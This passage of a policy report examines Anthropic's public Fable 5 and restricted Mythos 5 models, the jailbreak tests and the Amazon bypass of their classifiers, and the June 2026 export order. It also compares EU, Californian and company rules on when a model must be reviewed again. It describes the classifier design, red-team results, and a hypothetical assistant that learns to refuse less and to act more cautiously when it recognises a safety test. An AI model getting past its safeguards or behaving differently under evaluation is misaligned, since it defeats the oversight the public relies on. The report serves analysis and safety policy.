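The American case for the Trident tubes depended on continuing inspections, which broke down. The State Department says Russia refused American inspections on its territory from 2022 and announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty. The United States responded by withholding some of its own data and notifications. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* (December 2023) still listed the American conversions among the issues Russia could pursue if both sides returned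 to the treaty.

They did not return to it, and New START expired in February 2026. This left the two countries without a shared limit on such weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The treaty no longer entitles Russian inspectors to examine the tubes or requires the United States to keep them disabled.

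## One model in two versions: Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and the export order of June 2026

Russia never accepted American assurances that the Aegis Ashore launchers lacked the software to fire Tomahawks. In June 2026, US officials faced a similar question about how far to trust software that blocked a new AI model's hacking capabilities. Anthropic, an American company, had released the model in two versions, a public one with the block and a restricted-access one without it. Three days after the release, the government issued an export order restricting both versions.

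### The same weights under two names

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and, at the same price, Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as "two configurations" of one new model, with the same weights.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, a programme it had started in April because it considered an earlier model, Mythos Preview, too good at attacking software for general release. Anthropic said then that it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards, and Fable 5 was its first attempt to do so.

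Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI models. The cybersecurity screening has two stages. A probe reads the model's activations during every conversation and flags suspicious conversations. A separate language model then examines those conversations, and the two results together determine whether the user gets an answer.

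When a request to Fable 5 is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. A blocked request through the API returns a refusal with a reason, unless the developer has chosen an automatic fallback. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions, in which the public was in effect using the same model as the vetted users.

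Anthropic deliberately made the biology block broad. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but with Fable 5 it redirected most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. One reason was that Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models in a test of predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. This skill could help gene therapists, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

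Anthropic set the permissions for cybersecurity and biology separately. Glasswing partners got the model with its cyber safeguards lifted. A planned programme for biology researchers would lift the safeguards on biology and chemistry but keep the cyber ones. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called the researchers' version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. The two names covered at least three configurations, so a name alone didn't show what a user could do.

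The arrangement resembles encryption activation, in which a maker unlocks a function for one customer at a time. But Anthropic's customers never have a copy of the model, so the company can also turn the function off.

### Testing the model and testing the block

Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, to measure what the underlying model could do.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
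|---|---|---|
| Building a working attack from known faults in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench: share of the steps towards a full attack completed, on 41 faults in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz: share of targets in which the model found a memory fault that caused a crash | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| CyberGym: reproducing a known fault from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

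The gap is widest in building a working attack and narrowest in reproducing a known fault, so sending a request to Opus 4.8 removes most of the ability to turn a fault into an attack but much less of the ability to find faults.

AISI tested early versions of the model and judged that it could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside them. The model finished the simulation The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It never finished a similar simulation with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, but neither did any other model AISI had tested.

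Anthropic did not publish separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5 because it expected the classifiers to route nearly all such work to Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody in these runs was trying to evade the classifiers, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would stop a determined attacker.

To get better evidence, Anthropic and outside testers tried to jailbreak the model, which means getting past its safeguards, often with unusual prompts. A universal jailbreak unlocks most or all of the blocked tasks, while a task-specific jailbreak unlocks only one.

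| Tester | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | Answers to single harmful questions within a few hours; some multi-step tasks after about two more days, but no reliable completion of long ones |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | No success in 2,000 submissions |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two task-specific jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One method that exploited a fault in Firefox, after five days of adapting it; jailbreaks on several simpler tasks |
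| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

The two bug bounties are less reassuring than they seem because most of the attempts were on a different model with a similar block, and the contestants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after being blocked, as a real attacker could. AISI's result is more worrying because it took so little time, and AISI was still testing when Fable 5 launched.

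Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. The classifiers would not help if someone stole the weights. Anthropic thought that a determined attempt by a sophisticated and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of accessing the model's biology skills without the safeguards, for example through such a theft.

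### From the Amazon report to the shutdown

The government helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to a person close to Anthropic cited in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. Officials then learned of a finding by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

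According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

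Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The Amazon finding can't fully explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards for a jailbreak to defeat. Officials may have worried about foreign access to the model underlying both versions, or they may have distrusted some of the vetted users. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials had objected to Anthropic sharing Mythos with partners they considered too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

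| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | No licence needed for named organisations |
| 30 June | Licence requirement lifted | Licence requirement lifted |
| 1 July | Back for users worldwide | Back for approved US organisations, with talks on other partners continuing |

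### Why the less restricted version came back first

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. Semafor reported that the annex listed more than 100 organisations, all in the United States, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

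Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, therefore returned four days before the government cleared Fable 5. This makes sense if officials were judging the users as well as the model. They could examine a list of organisations and decide which to trust with Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 would be open to anyone in the world and depended on a classifier that Amazon's researchers had just got past.

A list has its own weaknesses, because an approved organisation can have a dishonest employee or lose control of an account. Officials can also misjudge an organisation, as they apparently thought Anthropic had done. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He could do so because Anthropic still hosted the model.

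Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which slightly inconveniences many users.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's specialists thought highly of safeguards that its Secretary had found inadequate. The 99% figure applies only to one known technique, so it can't show how many others remain.

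Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, describes the preceding 18 days as a negotiation "outside of public view". Officials never said publicly what a classifier would have to achieve for a model like Fable 5 to stay available.

### Two readings of the bypass

A successful jailbreak could give anyone with an internet connection the abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted users. The public was using the same weights, so an attacker would only need to get a request past the classifiers, without stealing anything or training a model. On this reading, a working bypass is an emergency even if the first person to find it does nothing harmful with it.

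*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out Anthropic's account and that of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the June jailbreak gave users "the operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He presented the export order as a last resort.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed very little. It gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an attack. If the classifier had caught the request, it would have sent it to Opus 4.8, which could do the same work if its own safeguards allowed it.

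The company also explained why a bypass need not reach anything dangerous. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that they are less likely to miss a harmful one. Suppose a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, and requests above 80 are clearly harmful, but the company blocks everything above 30. A trick that gets a request with a score of 40 past the classifier has bypassed the block without reaching anything clearly harmful. Anthropic said the Amazon technique was this kind of bypass, and that the margin between what is blocked and what is clearly harmful was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

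The comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the tasks in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, which might also have worked on harder requests. Anthropic's own results show that Opus 4.8 finds many of the same faults as Mythos 5 but rarely builds a working attack on Firefox, so a bypass that worked for that kind of request would have given users an ability they could not reliably get from Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Lutnick's letter gave no evidence to the contrary, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

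Neither side was neutral. Anthropic was losing sales of its best models, and the administration had already put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The published evidence better supports Anthropic's position on what Amazon found. Officials had more reason to worry about what others might find next, especially since AISI had needed only hours to get answers to single questions.

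Even so, the order addressed that worry poorly, because it covered foreign nationals but not American criminals, who could have used the same bypass. The shutdown blocked both groups only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The government used export law because that let it act within a day. Under the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for certain transactions, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. No previous order had covered every foreign national in the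 world.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other lets it send "is informed" letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, though that risk is an odd basis for stopping a Canadian company from using a model to run its software.

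A more basic difficulty is that the weights never left the country. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest to fit into export law because they are a technology in the ordinary sense. Customers never receive them, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. The deemed export rule treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign. Rozenshtein warns that a control on the weights could shut out some of the researchers who would have to fix the model.

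Outputs do cross borders, and some might qualify as technology, which the law defines to include information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool could meet that definition. However, Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick identified no controlled items for which the models were necessary. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he named the models, not particular outputs, which did not yet exist.

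That leaves access, which the order stopped in practice. Access by a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export only if it amounts to a "release" of technology or source code. The Harvard essay argues that it doesn't, because a user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't one either.

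The department could answer that users can copy much of a model's knowledge by distillation, so letting them query the model amounts to handing it over. The essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which the machine runs. The rule on deemed exports excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release either.

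This seems to be the right reading of the rule, but the comparison with reconstructing a large program is weaker in practice, because distillation can take very few examples and so may be much easier. A government could reasonably want to control distillation, but it would have a stronger case under a rule that explicitly covered it.

Past practice also favours Anthropic's customers. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote access to software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access by foreigners. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought the existing law was insufficient.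 The bill isn't conclusive evidence of this, since legislatures sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has, but their reading fits the bureau's earlier opinions.

The Harvard essay considers whether another agency could have done the same thing with a stronger legal basis. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but they rest on a different statute. That statute bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

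Rozenshtein is somewhat less critical of the government than the Harvard essay. He finds the legal framework plausible on its face, and thinks a ban on all foreign access might be defensible as a precaution if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. But he finds it "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export, so even on his account the order was weakest on the point that affected most people. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes a mismatch between possession of a technology, which export law was written to control, and access to a capability.

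Mayer Brown describes a broad and a narrow reading of the order. On the broad reading, any company that lets foreigners use an American AI model over the internet, or employs foreigners to maintain it, may need a licence. On the narrow reading, the government was only trying to stop two models from producing certain dangerous outputs. The firm suggests that the bureau could settle the matter by publishing a control list entry with technical thresholds, so that developers would know in advance which models it covered.

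### A lawsuit without a ruling

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

The court never decided the question. Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the order and Legion regained access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. One of the firm's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

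The withdrawal leaves the government free to try the same approach again and developers unsure whether they would win if they resisted. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which was probably the quickest way to get its models back, but it meant that the party with the most at stake never tested the legal theory in court.

### A scale for the severity of a bypass

Part of the trouble in June was that the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. On the day the order ended, Anthropic proposed a scale with four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The first two criteria concern what the attacker gains, and the other two concern how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

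| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or other common tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of targets | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already well known and available online |

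The Amazon technique would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. Trajectory Labs' attack on Firefox would score low on ease because it needed custom software and repeated attempts, and low on breadth because it did not work on other tasks. AISI's early jailbreak covered questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so it would score higher on breadth, but it took experts to find.

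These examples show why the single label "jailbroken" isn't much use. It doesn't show how much a jailbreak unlocks or how many people know about it. A jailbreak that only three people know may unlock almost everything and need an urgent fix before anybody publishes it, whereas a routine fix is enough for one that millions have seen but that unlocks nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic promised to start work on countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers were using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks.

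The proposal has no formula for combining the four scores, so two assessors could agree on every score and still disagree about the overall severity. The scores can also change quickly, since discoverability rises as soon as someone posts the technique online, and capability gain falls whenever a competitor releases a model that can do the same thing. If a developer measures each jailbreak only against what is already available, small increases in danger can add up, as they can with a series of open-weight releases.

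The scale alone would not have ended the June dispute, because the two sides disagreed about capability gain itself. But it might have made the dispute easier to settle. Officials could have named a task that Fable 5 performed under the jailbreak and that weaker models could not, and CAISI could have tested that claim.

### What the later versions kept

Anthropic has kept separate public and restricted versions, but it has loosened the limits on the public one. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early August the company had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could help someone do harm. People could then use Fable 5 for some biology work that was blocked in June.

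Anthropic released the next versions at the start of September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 was limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky cybersecurity work as before, except for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Less than three months after the Amazon report, the public version would therefore do work very similar to what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get. This fits Anthropic's claim that the original finding was minor, though Anthropic itself made both that claim and the decision to allow the work.

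The 5.2 versions of 9 November have the same structure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they share one underlying model and that Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programmes, for cybersecurity or the life sciences.

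## Which changes after release call for a new review

In August 2026, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology blocks without releasing a new model, so users had a different configuration from the one testers had examined in June. Whether a change like this requires a new evaluation depends on the applicable law or company policy. Existing review triggers are based on how much computing a change took, how long ago the last review was, what the model can now do, or what the developer lets people do with it.

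### Changes to an AI system

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. A system needs a new review after a "substantial modification". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current definition. A change counts only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect whether the system meets those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

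Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, a high-risk use under the Act, and later adds a tool that reads applicants' social media accounts. If the assessment never mentioned the tool and it makes the rankings less accurate, the company has probably made a substantial modification. Monthly retraining would not count as one if the company had planned it and described it in the assessment. Defence engineers similarly decide what to retest by asking whether a change affects something the buyer relied on.

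This trigger can cover a new tool, a removed safeguard or a fine-tuned version, but only in a high-risk system. A general chatbot that becomes much better at hacking may have no conformity assessment to reopen. The high-risk duties will also apply later than planned, because amendments that took effect on 27 July gave businesses more time to comply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

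Because the Act separates systems from models, someone has to decide which of the two a change affects. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which this distinction determined who was to blame. A court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It blamed the app rather than the underlying model because components the developers had added around the model had elicited the behaviour.

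### The one-third test

The EU AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes responsible for the result. The European Commission (2025) proposed in its guidelines that the modifier becomes the provider of the new version, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. The Commission wants to catch significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models), and it treats computing as an indication of such changes.

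If a modifier does not know how much computing it took to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it is not. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk and that one trained with more than 10²³ is general-purpose.

The Commission made the threshold relative because training a large model takes more computing than training a small one on the same data. A fixed threshold would catch modest changes to large models and miss big changes to small ones. But the relative threshold is oddly permissive for the largest models. If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an outsider could use almost 10²⁶ more to modify it without becoming a provider. That is nearly ten times the amount at which the Act presumes that a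 new model is among the most advanced.

The European Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the test at the time and called the test primarily forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models with little regulatory burden. The FAQ also says that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

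The test never applies to the company that made the original model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any further training by the original provider, including fine-tuning, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a host's service, it is less clear who has modified it, because the customer chooses the data while the host keeps the weights. The Commission would decide case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

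### A thousand examples

A small company might fine-tune an open-weight model that has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 50 trillion tokens. It might use 1,000 worked solutions to security problems, each 10,000 tokens long and written by a stronger model, and train on the set five times. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token.

| | Tokens | Operations |
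|---|---|---|
| Original training | 50 trillion | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| One-third threshold | | 10²⁵ |
| Fine-tuning | 50 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with a millionth of the computing used to train the original, and the model's success rate on a set of difficult attacks rises from 10% to 45%. Those success rates are invented, but distillation can work with about as many examples as this fine-tuning would use. The company would have to repeat the fine-tuning more than 300,000 times to reach the computing threshold, so it can publish the new version without becoming a provider under the guidelines.

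Wei and colleagues' work on a hacking agent shows that a real improvement can take far less computing than the threshold. The H100 chip they used can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so in eight hours it could do at most about 3 × 10¹⁹. That is about a thousandth of the lower of the Commission's two fallback thresholds, which is a third of 10²³ operations. Some of their methods changed only the prompts or the scaffold, and the test doesn't count those changes because they involve no training.

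The Commission set the threshold because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The guidelines therefore make sense only if the original provider is expected to foresee the effects of smaller modifications. In the example, the developer of the open-weight model should have tested what 1,000 good examples could do before publishing the weights.

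### What the Code of Practice asks of the original developer

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out much of that responsibility. The Code is voluntary, but providers of models with systemic risk can follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Before release, a provider that has signed the Code must assess the risks in full and explain in a Model Report why they are acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, so each provider partly decides what triggers a new review of its model.

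The provider must reopen the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its explanation. The Code gives several examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more computing time.
- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
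- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Better test methods have appeared, or there are other signs that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

A provider that deliberately changes its own model must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version. If the reason for a new assessment comes from elsewhere, such as a scaffold that outsiders have published, the provider has a "reasonable" time after finding out. The Code doesn't put a number on "materially" or "reasonable", so two careful providers could treat the same new tool differently.

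Removing a safeguard is not on the list of examples, but it would usually mean reopening the assessment, because the case for releasing a model often depends on its safeguards. The Code also treats versions with different tools, fine-tuning or safeguards as versions of one model, and the provider has to consider the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards.

Providers must also update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if nothing has changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed. This last exemption depends partly on quick benchmarks, which may not reveal a latent capability, but the provider must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

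Between full assessments, providers run lighter tests at trigger points they choose. These can be based on time, training compute, inference compute, user access or the tools the model has. Providers must also allow a safety margin for improvements after the assessment.

The appendix on elicitation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes how hard providers must try to elicit a model's capabilities during a full assessment. They must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being assessed. They must also match the tools and scaffolds they expect users to have. These include any already used with similar models, unless the provider can rule out similar use of its own. If a competitor's model already works inside a popular hacking scaffold, a company should therefore test its own model in that scaffold. If a new kind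 of scaffold appears a month later, either the safety margin must cover it or the company must do a new assessment.

In *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' testing with this appendix. Its examples of adapting computing time include flexible token limits in security tests and counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The comparison covers models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is a year out of date.

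### American rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a report.

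SB 53 can cover a new tool, a lifted safeguard or a fine-tuned version, but only if the criteria the developer sets do. Developers can adapt their criteria as methods change, and the public can compare criteria across companies. But developers also have a reason to set them high, so that fewer changes qualify. The law requires disclosure, not approval, so a developer can release the modified model on the same day as the report. An outsider who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a small dataset would probably have no duty to report the change.

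The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the federal government's main rule on pre-release testing. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence.

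The order does not call for a new review when a model changes after release. A developer could offer a fine-tuned version for testing as though it were a new model, but it would not have to. It also would not have to report adding a tool or lifting a safeguard, and the test would not measure the capabilities that became available when a developer lifted a block on biology. When officials became worried about Fable 5 ten days after the President signed the order, they used export law to restrict it.

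Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none was law in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A fine-tuned version released as a new model would need approval, but a new tool or a lifted safeguard would need it only if the regulator treated the changed product as a new release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of all three kinds of change without waiting for a report. Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have no fixed standard for rechecking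 a model after any of these changes.

| Rule | New tool | Lifted safeguard | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | If unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Same condition | Same condition |
| EU one-third test | No | No | Only if an outsider uses enough computing |
| EU Code of Practice | If the change is material | If the case for release depended on it | If the change is material and the provider knows of it |
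| SB 53 | If the developer's criteria cover it | Same condition | Same condition, for the developer's own versions |
| Executive order of June 2026 | No | No | Only if the developer offers it |

### What the companies promise

Company policies matter more because SB 53 and the Code leave so much to the developer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies it studied share a basic design. Each sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons, and commits the company to test whether its models are approaching them and to strengthen security and safeguards if they are. The policies differ in when the company has to test again.

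Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic would carry out a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had built up. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing. The six-month rule applied even if Anthropic had not trained a larger model, because people might have learned to get more out of the old one. Version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, relies more on dates, with risk reports every three to six months.

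In May 2024, Google DeepMind adopted a similar rule, aiming to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its 2025 framework replaced these fixed numbers with regular tests to detect when a model is approaching a threshold, and the company may test more often if progress speeds up. This is more flexible, but outsiders can no longer tell from the policy when the next test is due.

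OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has the clearest rule for when a change in permission calls for a new review. The rule covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights, if the earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply as a result. It also covers small updates that prove unexpectedly capable. Adding a major new tool would probably count, as would lifting a safeguard that the earlier report relied on.

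The OpenAI framework also covers elicitation techniques developed after a review. Evaluators test a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the best scaffolds available at the time, and fine-tune it if the company plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its tests as needed. It doesn't commit to a date for reassessment, so if a powerful scaffold appeared in March, the framework would not settle whether OpenAI should retest its older models in April or wait for the next release.

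### Models that learn while people use them

These rules are easiest to apply when a model stays the same between releases. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains why continual learning would make this harder. At present, a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and then releases it. Under continual learning, the weights keep changing as people use the model, so the model they use later differs from the one reviewers tested.

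Continual learning changes a model's weights, and nobody has a reliable way to remove one lesson from them. What a model learned about refusing harmful requests is stored in the same weights, so later learning can weaken it. A chatbot that remembers a user's name, by contrast, looks up stored text, which its developer can delete if it turns out to be harmful.

The Oxford analysis uses an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, to describe three ways a review could become outdated without anyone attacking the model. CodeBot might learn about attack methods from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might learn to refuse less often, because many users who object to a refusal are professionals with legitimate work, and agreeing with them earns good feedback. Or it might learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously when it sees one.

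Small updates can add up to a large change without any one of them requiring a new review. Suppose CodeBot refuses 95% of harmful requests when reviewers test it, and learning after release lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points a day. If a new review is required only when the refusal rate drops at least two points from one day's version to the next, no update ever requires one, and after 180 days CodeBot refuses only 77%. A rule that compared each day's version with the one reviewers tested would require a new review on day 20.

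Rules based on versions would work badly for such a system. SB 53 depends on a developer deciding that it has a "substantially modified version", and CodeBot has no natural point for that decision. The one-third test doesn't apply to a developer's own training, so the host could keep CodeBot learning for years without triggering it. In a high-risk system, a provider that planned for the learning in its original assessment might never make a substantial modification. The Code of Practice would in principle work better, because its trigger is a material change in the model rather than a new version, but the provider still has to notice the change.

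Drift bounds, suggested in the Oxford analysis, would require a new evaluation when a model moves too far from its tested state. It is hard to decide how to measure that distance. The change in the weights would be a poor measure, since training just thirteen numbers can have a large effect. Measuring behaviour is more useful, but it requires repeated testing, and a model that learns from its conversations could learn from the tests. A host could avoid this by testing a frozen copy and deleting it afterwards, although the live model would keep changing in the meantime.

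The other suggestions include detailed logs of what the model has learned, separate parts of the network for safety and for learning, and real-time monitoring by regulators. Researchers might also check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update. According to the analysis, none of these is fully developed, and as of January 2026, continual learning had not arrived at scale for frontier models and was probably some way off.

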